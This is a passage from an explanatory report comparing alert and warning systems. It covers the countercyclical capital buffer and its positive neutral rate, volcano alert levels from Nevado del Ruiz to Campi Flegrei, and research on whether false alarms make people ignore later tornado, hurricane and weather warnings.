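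Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, had compared the credit gap with other possible indicators and found that it performed best, rising smoothly and well above trend before the most serious crises. Property and share prices also rose above trend before crises, but fell back well before banks got into trouble, so a buffer tied to them would have been released too early. Loan losses were low in both healthy expansions and dangerous booms. The extra interest that risky borrowers pay gave a good warning before 2008 but a poor one in earlier American cycles.

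The committee's data cover 24 banking crises. In the year before the crisis, the gap averaged more than 2 in all nine of the most severe cases, in seven of nine other crises with domestic causes, and in only three of the six that came mainly through banks' exposures abroad. Germany's banks got into trouble in 2007 because they had lost money on foreign assets. Credit at home was subdued, so Germany's gap averaged about −11 in the year before.

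This record is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it appears, because the committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 based on the same crises. It set the lower threshold so that banks following the guide would start building capital two or three years before a major crisis, and the upper one so that their buffers would be full by the time it began.

Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, estimate that European banks would have built up about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006 if regulators had followed the guide, more than the roughly €240 billion that governments in the European Union later spent on supporting financial institutions. But this comparison adds up capital across many countries, and a surplus at one bank does not cover a loss at another. It also considers only the cost of rescues. Keeping credit flowing is harder, and according to Bank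 of England analysis, it would have required a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in Britain in 2007, well above the guide's maximum.

### Trouble with the trend

The filter is least reliable for the most recent quarter, the one officials care about, because it can't yet use the later data that helps it estimate earlier quarters. A new estimate a few years later may show that an apparent boom was part of a lasting rise in borrowing, or that an apparently normal year was already dangerous. Statistical agencies also revise their figures for credit and GDP.

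Döme and Sigmund summarize the economist James Hamilton's criticisms of the filter. He found that it treats the ends of a series inconsistently and can create patterns that are not in the underlying data. He proposed another method, but later research did not find it better. Other critics object to dividing credit by GDP, because the gap then tends to rise when the economy is weak. A regulator who followed the guide could therefore tighten requirements in a recession.

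The largest practical problem came after the financial crisis. A long boom raises the trend, which stays high after the boom ends. Suppose the trend has reached 150% of GDP and the credit-to-GDP ratio has fallen to 130%. The gap is −20 percentage points, and if the trend stayed at 150%, borrowing could grow by 22% of GDP before the guide indicated any buffer.

*Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Miettinen and Nier (2025), reports that credit-to-GDP gaps stayed negative for long periods after 2008. Many countries also looked at other indicators, but most kept their buffers at zero, partly because officials felt unable to act while the gap was so far below the threshold.

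### March 2020

The buffer's first worldwide test was the COVID-19 pandemic, a shock unrelated to credit. Miettinen and Nier count 17 countries that had a positive buffer when the pandemic struck and 66 that had the legal framework but a rate of zero. The 17 include some countries that had announced an increase but not yet applied it, and some whose buffer covered only certain kinds of lending.

Of the 17 countries that had a buffer, eleven released all of it and six kept some or all of it. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero in March 2020, and Norway cut its rate from 2.5% to 1%. Supervisors let banks run down their capital, although officials had worried beforehand that they would refuse to do so in a crisis.

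The releases seem to have helped. Miettinen and Nier review studies from Hong Kong, Britain and the European Union, which found that banks lent more after a release, especially those with little capital to spare. Governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were cutting interest rates at the same time, so the effect on total lending is hard to isolate. The British evidence helps because it concerns new mortgages, which the government's other pandemic relief did not cover. Some countries with no buffer to release relaxed their rules on recording bad loans instead. That also gave banks room to lend, but it hid losses, as forbearance towards American thrifts had done in the 1980s.

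The United States had no buffer to release because the Federal Reserve has kept its version, which applies to the largest banks, at zero since finalizing it in 2016. American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work* treats this record as a sign of failure. American officials did discuss using the buffer. Rocha, in *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer*, reported in May 2018 that experts disagreed about whether the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which check whether large banks could survive a severe recession, already did the same job. Stress tests can make banks hold more capital, but such a requirement helps lending in a crisis only if regulators are prepared to lower it.

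### Inaction bias

Economists call the tendency to delay such measures *inaction bias*. Raising the buffer has an immediate cost that banks will complain about, while the benefit is a milder crisis years later, perhaps under a different government. Officials who wait can always say the evidence is not yet clear. Lagaria (2021) writes in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* that inaction bias was widespread among EU member states before the pandemic.

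A rate of zero does not prove bias, however. Döme and Sigmund point out that other indicators also showed no excessive credit growth between 2015 and 2019, so many of these countries may have applied the original rules correctly.

Better evidence comes from comparing countries in similar economic conditions. Edge and Liang studied 58 countries, 14 of which had used the buffer by May 2019. By 2017, 47 of the 58 had a financial stability committee, which typically brings together the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. Edge and Liang put only 13 of these committees in the strongest group, for having features such as a legal basis, a designated chair, a voting procedure and some power to act or to make other agencies explain why they had not acted.

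After allowing for credit growth and other conditions, countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. They were also more responsive to credit growth, which suggests they were reacting to risk rather than raising requirements regardless of it. But countries whose committees had four or more member agencies were less likely to use the buffer than countries where a single agency was responsible.

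The study found that the chance a country used the buffer was 45% to 50% where a committee or the finance ministry set the rate, or where a committee formally advised on it, about three times the chance where the existing bank regulator decided. One might have expected the opposite, with politicians blocking the buffer and independent regulators raising it. Edge and Liang suggest that bank regulators are used to looking at individual banks, whereas a body with a new task has to set up a process for judging the whole system.

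Edge and Liang controlled for the severity of each country's banking crisis, because countries that suffered badly in 2008 might have wanted both strong committees and high buffers. The differences remained. This suggests that different decision-makers can respond differently to the same economic conditions, although the study includes only 14 users of the buffer, and Edge and Liang do not judge whether using it was right. They also suspect that governments created most of the weaker committees to show voters that they were doing something.

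Döme and Sigmund examined buffer rates in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from late 2014 to 2023 and found that neither the guide nor the additional indicators that EU authorities recommended explained the rates. How a country funded its bank supervisors predicted the rates better. If the guide gives zero for most countries, it cannot explain why some of them chose a higher rate, but it may still have discouraged the others from doing so.

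### A buffer for ordinary times

The best predictor in that study was whether a country had adopted a *positive neutral rate*. This is a buffer that banks hold when risks are neither low nor high, so that regulators can release it if a shock arrives without warning. Regulators can still raise the rate during a boom.

Britain adopted this approach in 2016, at a neutral rate of 1%. The Bank of England has since raised and cut the buffer twice, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024).

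| Decision | Rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 0.5% | First step towards the neutral rate |
| July 2016 | 0% | Vote to leave the European Union |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | Rebuilding |
| November 2017 | 1% | Neutral rate |
| 2019 | 2%, due in December 2020 | Higher neutral rate |
| March 2020 | 0% | Pandemic |
| December 2021 | 1% | Rebuilding |
| July 2022 | 2%, in force from July 2023 | Neutral rate |

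Credit conditions did not prompt either release, and the Bank could not have predicted the pandemic or the referendum result in time to build a buffer. But when the pandemic struck, the rate in force was only half of what the Bank had decided on, because banks still had nine months to meet the increase. Rebuilding the buffer then took until the summer of 2023, and the Bank would have had nothing to release if another shock had come in the first year or two.

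The Bank of England offset the move to 2% by lowering other requirements for British banks, so that the banking system's total capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same. More of that capacity now sits in a buffer that officials can release.

### What the neutral rate concedes

The original design relied on credit rising before a crisis, and on officials noticing and acting two or three years ahead. The neutral rate is meant to cover shocks that come without this warning, as well as cases where officials may read the warning too late or wait for better evidence. Buffer increases take up to a year to come into force, so a signal has to arrive early to be useful.

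Under the cost-loss rule, regulators who build the buffer in ordinary times are acting on the background probability of a shock, which is worthwhile only if C is low. Miettinen and Nier argue that C is low as long as banks are profitable and the buffer grows slowly, because banks can then meet the requirement by keeping some of their profits. Using a model, Herrera-Bravo, Pirovano and Scalone (2024) also found in *The importance of being positive* that gradual increases and healthy profits limit the cost. Before building the buffer, officials therefore need to know whether banks can afford it now, which is much easier to establish than whether a crisis is coming.

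The neutral rate also shifts the burden of proof. When the normal setting is zero, officials must show that credit is excessive before they can ask banks for more capital, whereas with a normal setting of 1% or 2%, those who want a lower rate have to explain why. Banks and politicians can still object, but they are objecting to a standing policy rather than a forecast.

The right size for the buffer is less settled. Muñoz and Smets (2024), in *The Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, calculate a best neutral rate of 1.8% to 2.5% for the euro area, but most countries have chosen lower rates. Some critics also complain that the buffer duplicates European countries' separate systemic risk buffer, which can already protect banks against outside shocks. The Florence School of Banking and Finance acknowledges the overlap but suggests that having both may not be a bad thing, given how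 severe shocks can be.

### Adoption up to 2026

The Basel Committee endorsed the neutral rate in 2022 as a voluntary option. By November 2024 it counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted or were adopting one. Eleven had chosen 1%, while Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland had chosen 2%. Several target dates fell in 2026, including January for South Africa, September for Poland's full rate, and October for Spain and Greece. South Africa's rules were still a proposal at the time.

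In some places the law allowed a buffer only when credit was growing too fast. Hong Kong amended its legislation in 2023 to remove that condition. In October 2024 it cut its rate from the neutral 1% to 0.5% to help banks support a weak economy, even though there was no financial crisis.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, also counted 17 adopters in January 2025, but only among countries in the European Economic Area. In a joint report with the European Central Bank, ESRB (2025) suggested giving the credit gap less prominence in EU law, because some countries thought the current wording prevented them from acting early. Most of the adopters planned to start raising requirements earlier but did not expect them to be higher at the peak of a boom.

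Regulators still look for signals. In June 2026 the Czech central bank, which had set its neutral rate at 1%, raised its buffer by a quarter of a percentage point, citing strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices, according to RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*. The following month Lithuania announced that its rate would rise to 1.25%, according to the ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026), but banks have until August 2027 to comply.

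## Volcano alert levels

Volcanologists monitor earthquakes, ground movement and gas, then choose an alert level largely by judgment. They have no formula like the Basel Committee's for turning measurements into a level. In most countries, somebody else decides whether people must leave.

Most of today's schemes date from the late 1980s and early 1990s. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) traces them to two events. In 1989, a Boeing 747 nearly crashed after flying into ash from Redoubt in Alaska, which led American scientists to create a colour code for pilots. In 1991, as unrest grew at Pinatubo in the Philippines, scientists there drew up a five-level scale to make their warnings easier for local officials to follow.

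### The American levels

In 2006, the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the country's volcano observatories, adopted four standard alert levels for people on the ground. It took the names of the top two from the National Weather Service because emergency managers already knew them (USGS 2006). The definitions below come from the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

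| Ground level | Usual aviation colour | State of the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity, no eruption |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background |
| Watch | Orange | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption at an uncertain time, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| Warning | Red | Hazardous eruption imminent, under way or suspected |

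The ground alert level and the aviation colour code can differ. USGS may combine a Watch with a red aviation code if an ash plume drifts into air routes but drops little ash on towns. USGS also uses Advisory when lowering the alert for a volcano that has calmed but might start again.

These levels describe the state of the volcano but do not require any action. Local officials decide on closures and evacuations. Other countries use different scales, and only the aviation colours are international, according to *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a page from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories. Pilots need one code because they cross many countries, while the scales used on the ground differ because volcanoes, instruments and the needs of people nearby vary widely.

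### Why unrest often ends quietly

Rising magma breaks rock, which causes earthquakes. It also pushes up the ground, which satellites and tilt sensors can detect. As the pressure on the magma falls, it releases gases such as carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. Scientists are more confident when all these signals strengthen together.

Magma often stalls underground and cools there. Hot water and gas can also lift the ground and set off earthquakes with no magma near the surface. At Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic basin west of Naples, the ground rose by more than three metres in total during crises in 1970–72 and 1982–84, with thousands of earthquakes but no eruption. The last eruption there, in 1538, followed an uplift of 19 metres in two years, according to the Italian Civil Protection Department's *Phlegraean Fields*. Someone measuring the first three metres of that uplift would have had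 little way of knowing whether an eruption would follow.

Some eruptions give almost no warning. In a *phreatic* explosion, heat turns underground water to steam, which bursts out even if no new magma has risen. These explosions are usually small for eruptions, but they can kill anyone near the crater.

### How scientists settle on a level

For *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level*, Fearnley (2013) interviewed people at five USGS observatories between 2007 and 2009. Scientists often struggled to agree on what a volcano was doing. The official definitions of the alert levels refer only to the volcano, but when scientists decided whether to change a level, they also negotiated over how the change would affect people nearby, including the economic damage it might cause.

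Fearnley's earlier thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011), is about the tension between the national standard and local conditions. The same word covers a lava flow in Hawaii that people can usually walk away from and an explosive volcano in the Cascades. Observatories could previously build a scheme around their own volcanoes and the officials they dealt with. A single scale is easier for federal agencies and the national press to follow, but it fits each place less well.

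Designers can also choose to base levels openly on risk. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, a paper on revising New Zealand's scale, shows how the boundaries between levels would then differ for an unpopulated island and a volcano inside a city. Indonesian scientists seem to have reasoned this way at Sinabung in 2013. Winson and colleagues report that the scientists did not raise the alert to the top level even as ash columns reached seven to ten kilometres, because few people on the ground were in danger. They waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would match the risk. That is sensible for the villagers, but outsiders who see a low level cannot tell whether the volcano is quiet or is active with few people at risk.

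### Two alarms without a major eruption

Events at Mammoth Lakes, a Californian ski resort, gave American scientists a particular reason to worry about economic effects. In May 1982 the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of three alert levels, for the surrounding area. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in May 1980, and the ground had risen by about 25 centimetres. Residents first read about the notice in the *Los Angeles Times*. No eruption followed, but businesses closed and house prices fell by roughly 40% on the usual estimate.

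A recession and high interest rates were already hurting resorts, so the notice probably caused only part of the damage. Still, the case shows a problem with the cost-loss rule. The notice prescribed no action, so under the rule C was close to zero. The actual cost came from the reactions of tourists and house buyers, which the USGS did not control. The agency soon replaced its three levels with a single formal warning for serious threats, which spared towns such notices but also removed the early, mild step.

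The alarm at La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, was far more expensive. Steam explosions began on July 8, 1976, and on August 15 the authorities ordered about 72,000 people to leave. Most stayed away for three and a half months. The explosions continued, but no magma reached the surface and nobody died. French scientists quarrelled in public throughout. Some mistakenly believed they had found fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of rising magma. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted that the volcano was only venting steam.

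Tazieff was right about the outcome, but the evacuation could still have been the right decision. In 1902 Mont Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people. If La Soufrière had just a 1% chance of an eruption that would kill half of those in its way, the expected death toll from staying would have been 360. The officials' problem was that the scientists made conflicting claims with certainty and gave them no agreed probability to weigh against the cost of evacuating.

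### Warnings that did not keep people away

In 1985, officials in Colombia chose not to evacuate the town of Armero before Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, erupted. The volcano had shown signs of unrest for about a year, and in October scientists released a map that put Armero in the path of mudflows. Evacuating early would have been expensive and unpopular, and no agreed signal required anyone to order it. On the night of November 13, an eruption melted part of the ice. The mud took more than two hours to reach Armero, long enough for people to walk to higher ground, but most never received a clear order to leave. About 23,000 people died.

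New Zealand had a graded system when Whakaari, a volcanic island popular with tourists, erupted on December 9, 2019. Scientists had raised the level from 1 to 2 three weeks earlier. On New Zealand's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, level 2 is the highest without an eruption. Raising the level did not close the island, and tour companies kept bringing visitors. Of the 47 people there, 22 died. An operator who had seen earlier periods at level 2 end without an eruption could easily come to see that level as normal, but the cost of cancelling tours was small compared with the possible loss of life.

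Japan's levels are tied more closely to action. They run from 1 to 5, and at level 2 people must keep away from the crater. Mount Ontake was at level 1, then labelled "normal", when a phreatic eruption struck on September 27, 2014, a fine Saturday in the hiking season. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, many of them near the summit. The criteria for considering level 2 included 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day, and instruments had recorded 52 on September 10 and 85 the next day. But the ground showed no clear swelling, and the Japan Meteorological Agency kept the level at 1.

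A restriction around the crater would probably have saved many of those hikers. Ontake's alert system prescribed one, but the agency did not raise the alert to the level that would have triggered it. At Whakaari, scientists did raise the level, but this did not trigger a closure. After the Ontake eruption, the agency dropped the word "normal" from level 1 and now uses that level to remind people that the volcano is active.

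### How often levels rise in time

These disasters are famous, so they may not be typical. Winson and colleagues collected alert-level records for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They compared the alert levels, starting 30 days before each eruption, with the date it began.

| What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It never changed | 75 | 39% |
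| It rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| It rose beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| It rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Alert levels therefore rose in advance, and stayed up, for only about one eruption in five. Many of the others were minor. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 scored 2 or less on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8. These include small ash puffs and steam explosions that give scientists few warning signs. The success rate for larger eruptions was higher, but still only about 30%.

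Better equipment seems to improve warnings. Observatories raised alert levels appropriately before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, and before 43% at those with three or four and other good instruments. Observatories with more instruments also tend to have more staff, so the instruments may not account for the whole difference.

A third of all alerts ended without an eruption. The share was 42% at volcanoes whose vents had sealed between eruptions, where magma has to force a new path and may fail several times, and 28% at volcanoes with open vents. Winson and colleagues count all these alerts as appropriate because the volcano was restless, and on that basis 55% of all alerts were appropriate. This is fair if an alert level only describes the volcano's current state, but a measure that treats every alert without an eruption as correct cannot show whether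 an observatory warns too often.

Their main advice is to raise alert levels more readily, before the evidence is clear. The frequency of late and missing alerts supports this advice. They suspect that some observatories hold back for fear of alarming the public or deterring tourists, as happened at Mammoth Lakes. The record improved after about 2003, and alerts without an eruption also became more common. Both changes would make sense if scientists had grown more willing to act under uncertainty.

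### Putting numbers on expert judgment

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in 1995. Scientists there wanted to avoid repeating the quarrel on Guadeloupe, so they used *structured expert elicitation*, a procedure for combining the judgments of experts who disagree. The British scientist Willy Aspinall ran it, using a method developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands.

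1. Each expert answers test questions whose true answers the organizer knows, such as figures from past eruptions. For each one the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten.
2. The organizer scores the answers. Experts lose marks if the truth falls outside their ranges too often, and also if their ranges are so wide that they are useless.
3. The experts then estimate the real unknowns, such as the chance that a flow of hot gas and rock will reach a certain village within six months. The organizer averages the answers, giving more weight to those who scored well.

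Suppose three experts put that chance at 5%, 20% and 40%, and their scores give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The combined estimate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 40, or 13%. A simple average would give about 22%. If officials had decided to evacuate at 15%, they would evacuate under the simple average but not under the weighted estimate.

The method gives officials one figure and a record of how scientists reached it, and it stops the most senior or most confident person from dominating. But experts who do well on test questions may still forecast a particular volcano badly, and experts trained on the same theories can all make the same mistake. Even a good estimate cannot make people comply with an evacuation. In June 1997, pyroclastic flows on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the zone that the authorities had evacuated.

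### Who should make the decision

With elicitation, scientists could state the probability of an eruption, and civil authorities could decide in advance what probability calls for closing a road or emptying a town. In the cost-loss rule, scientists know most about p, but they have no special authority over C and B, which involve weighing livelihoods against lives. A scientist who picks an alert level that triggers an evacuation is in effect making that trade-off for everyone.

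Papale argues in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that alert levels imply scientists can predict eruptions better than their knowledge of a volcano allows. Ordered levels suggest that a volcano will move up through them one at a time.

The same complaint can be made about probabilities. A figure of 7% for a volcano that last erupted centuries ago rests on very few comparable cases, and it may look more exact than a colour does. Doyle, McClure and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose to evacuate a hypothetical town when the forecast gave the likelihood in words instead of numbers. Officials who have never faced an eruption may need scientists to tell them what a figure means, and a strict division of roles could discourage scientists from speaking plainly. Papale's own diagram of the process shows scientists and decision-makers in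 constant exchange.

The division of labour seems right as long as the authorities commit to a threshold beforehand. If they don't, scientists can feel they have done their duty by reporting a number, and officials can wait for a higher one. Something like this happened before the Armero disaster.

### Campi Flegrei

Italy has written much of this division into its plans for Campi Flegrei, where about 500,000 people live in the "red zone" that fast flows of hot gas and rock could reach. The Civil Protection Department declares the level after consulting the region and a national commission of experts. The prime minister announces the pre-alarm and alarm phases, when the heaviest measures apply.

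A decree of October 30, 2025 revised the levels. The table combines the Italian Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) with its *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025).

| Level and state | Typical signs | Chance of eruption | Main actions in the matching phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, quiescent | No lasting uplift, hardly any earthquakes | Very low | Monitoring and planning |
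| Yellow, low unrest | Slow uplift, occasional weak earthquakes | Low | Closer monitoring, review of plans |
| Yellow, medium unrest | Moderate uplift, frequent earthquakes, a few of magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium-low | Still closer monitoring, exercises |
| Orange, high unrest | Faster uplift, repeated earthquakes of 4 to 4.5 | Medium | National state of emergency, evacuation of hospitals and prisons, help for people who choose to leave |
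| Orange, very high unrest | Rapid uplift, earthquakes of 4.5 to 5 | Medium-high | All emergency plans for the red zone in operation |
| Red, pre-eruptive | Rapid uplift, very frequent earthquakes of up to 5 | Very high | Evacuation of the whole red zone |

Unlike an American Warning, the red level comes with a plan to evacuate half a million people. The department expects red to last hours or days, and the national plan has allowed 72 hours for the evacuation. To be sure of finishing in time, the government might have to order it at orange, when experts put the chance of an eruption no higher than "medium-high". The table gives no figures for such phrases, so nobody can compare them with the losses an evacuation would cause. The volcano may also skip levels, so the department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025), an annex to the decree, allows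 a jump to red from any level.

Campi Flegrei has been at yellow alert since 2012. ANSA's *Level of alert in Campi Flegrei may have to be raised* (2023) reports that the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, told a parliamentary committee in November 2023 that the level might have to rise. It stayed at yellow. Residents learn little from a colour that lasts for more than a decade, as Americans found with the terrorism codes. Splitting yellow in two in 2025 let officials acknowledge that the unrest had grown to "medium" without evacuating hospitals.

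On July 31, 2026, an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 cut power and damaged buildings around Naples (Reuters' *Magnitude 4.7 quake strikes near Italy’s Naples, causing outages and damage* (2026)). It was the strongest recorded in the current crisis, according to Sky TG24's *Campi Flegrei, possono arrivare scosse più forti?* (2026), but the alert level stayed at yellow. The new scheme's table lists earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 only at very high unrest and above. Under the rule used at American nuclear plants, where the worst single reading determines the emergency class, that earthquake could have raised the level to orange.

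Italian scientists weigh the signals together instead. INGV (2026), the national institute that monitors the volcano, stressed after the earthquake that its assessment rests on all the data. The magnitude was uncertain by 0.3 either way, and the institute's Naples observatory, Osservatorio Vesuviano (2026), found no sign of significant change in the short term. Its later measurements support that reading. Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026) reports that the pattern of uplift did not change noticeably apart from the jolt itself, and that in the last week of November the ground was still rising by about 10 millimetres a month and the strongest earthquake was magnitude 2.4. Staying at yellow was reasonable. But the table does not specify how many signals must worsen before the level rises, so outsiders cannot check the decision against a firm rule.

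The level also measures only the danger of an eruption, not damage from the earthquakes, which were already driving people from their homes. Inspections after July 31 forced 2,129 people in the town of Pozzuoli to move out (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Campi Flegrei* (2026)). In November the government published a decree providing €1 billion over ten years, including contributions for housing (Montagna's *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei* (2026)).

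## What the cases show about thresholds, false alarms and late declarations

The eight systems deal with dangers that develop over periods ranging from minutes to decades. The table compares them, using the 2009 version of WHO's influenza phases. The last column gives the most prominent error in each system's record.

| System | Signal | Rule or judgment | Declarer | Prescribed response | Public or secret | Typical error |
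|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant classes | Instrument readings and plant conditions | Rule, with freedom to go higher | The plant's shift staff | Detailed duties for the plant and local government | Public | Minor alarms that come to nothing |
| DEFCON | Intelligence and political events | Judgment | President and secretary of defense, or commanders | Detailed plans for each command | Secret | Overreaction to a threat that may be a bluff |
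| WHO influenza phases | Geographic spread | Published thresholds, applied with some judgment | Director-general | Little directly, but national plans and vaccine contracts followed the phases | Public | Top level for a mild virus |
| WHO emergencies (PHEIC) | Outbreak reports | Judgment | Director-general | Non-binding recommendations | Public | Late declaration |
| Prompt corrective action | Capital ratios | Rule | Nobody, since reported figures set the category | Limits on growth, then sanctions, then closure | Can be worked out from reported figures | Late action |
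| British bank stages | Seven factors, from capital to governance | Judgment | Prudential Regulation Authority | Mostly optional measures | Secret | Unknown to outsiders |
| Countercyclical buffer | Credit-to-GDP gap and other indicators | Guided discretion | National authority | Banks hold more capital | Public | Rate left at zero |
| Volcano levels | Earthquakes, ground movement, gas | Mostly judgment | Observatory or civil authority | None in most countries | Public | Level raised late or not at all |

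The most common problem in the table is acting late or not at all, although the designers of these systems mostly worried about this and tried to prevent it.

### Choosing what to measure

Early signals tend to be less reliable. Bank capital is a lagging indicator that rarely gives a false alarm. Few of the American banks that became undercapitalized around 2008 recovered, but the warning came too late for those that failed. A *leading indicator* changes before the harm occurs, which gives people time to act, but it is more often wrong. For example, about a third of volcano alerts end without an eruption.

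An alert system with several levels can tie minor precautions to an early signal and drastic measures to a late one. Prompt corrective action ties every step to a bank's capital, which is a late signal, so even its mildest step comes late.

Combining signals also changes the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. The detector described earlier catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet years. If we add a second detector with the same error rates, the two make their mistakes independently, and the danger occurs in 1% of years, the results are as follows.

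| Alarm sounds when | Dangers caught | Quiet years with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector sounds | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Either of two sounds | 99% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Both sound | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |

Nuclear plants use the "either" rule, under which the most serious single condition sets the emergency class. NORAD's officers looked for agreement between satellites and radar before concluding that an attack was under way. Both approaches need sources that do not share the same faults. American banks have four capital ratios, but all four depend on the same accounts, so leaving out bond losses made every one of Silicon Valley Bank's ratios too high.

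Some thresholds are also easier to check than others because they depend on observable conditions rather than assessments of risk. Staff can check within minutes whether a nuclear plant has lost power, and an inspector can check later whether they were right. An inspector would find it much harder to check a judgment that the chance of an eruption was "medium-high". But an observable condition also has to be relevant to the decisions that depend on it. In 2009, WHO could observe that influenza had spread to several regions, but this was little help in deciding how much vaccine to buy.

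### What goes with speed

The nuclear classes and NORAD's missile conferences both work within minutes. In both, the people who make the first decision see the data directly, have written procedures and can begin with steps that are easy to reverse. Nuclear staff also have a time limit and regular drills.

These features probably help, but reactors and missiles would force any system to act quickly, and instruments can measure them more easily than health workers can measure an epidemic in a war zone. Because the eight systems differ in almost every way, comparing them cannot show which feature makes the difference.

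Comparisons within one system are more informative. WHO declared an Ebola emergency much faster in 2026 than in 2014. In 2026 the affected governments agreed and the director-general did not wait for his committee. Well-equipped volcano observatories raised alert levels in time more often than less well-equipped ones, and countries with strong financial stability committees were more likely to use the capital buffer. Each of these differences could have other causes, but together they suggest that alert systems work better when they have good instruments, someone with clear authority to declare an alert, and the cooperation of those the alert will hurt.

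### Do people stop listening?

Officials who hesitate to issue a warning often say that false alarms would lead people to ignore real ones. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect* and have studied it mostly in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

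For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents soon after 17 weather events, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had done. In their model, the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18% lower in a county with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher. Yet people had little idea of the ratio. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, and this rating did not predict whether they acted. If false alarms did discourage people from acting, they apparently did so without people knowing how frequent they were. The difference may also reflect something about the counties that the researchers did not measure.

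A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported acting on a warning, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 44% agreed that they would be a little more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Their main feelings were relief and gratitude. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* examined 419 residents' responses to a heavy rain warning in 2023 and found that believing false alarms were frequent had no significant effect.

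Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, but evacuating for a hurricane can take days. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports on interviews with residents less than two weeks after Fran. The share who evacuated rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, and 76% of people made the same choice both times. Fran was stronger, so the rise does not rule out that the first false alarm made some people less willing to leave, but few of those who said they would stay next time mentioned false alarms. However, people relied on the Weather Channel, a television station, and Dow concluded that official advice had lost credibility.

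### An experiment with icy roads

Laboratory experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. LeClerc secretly set a computer aid to recommend salting at a different probability of freezing for each group.

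| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Students' average expected cost per night | Trust, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,056 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,019 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,012 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,020 | 2.8 |

Students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. Students whose aid missed the most freezes trusted it slightly more than the others did, but followed it less than those in the two middle groups. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference, although a somewhat higher threshold could help according to Roulston and Smith's model.

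Adding the probability of freezing to the advice cut students' average cost by about $50 a night, raised their trust and made them more likely to follow the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) draw the same lesson for public warnings in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. The experiment's stakes were a few dollars, and false alarms made up between 53% and 68% of the recommendations, so it provides little evidence about systems that are almost always right or wrong.

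### Why the studies disagree

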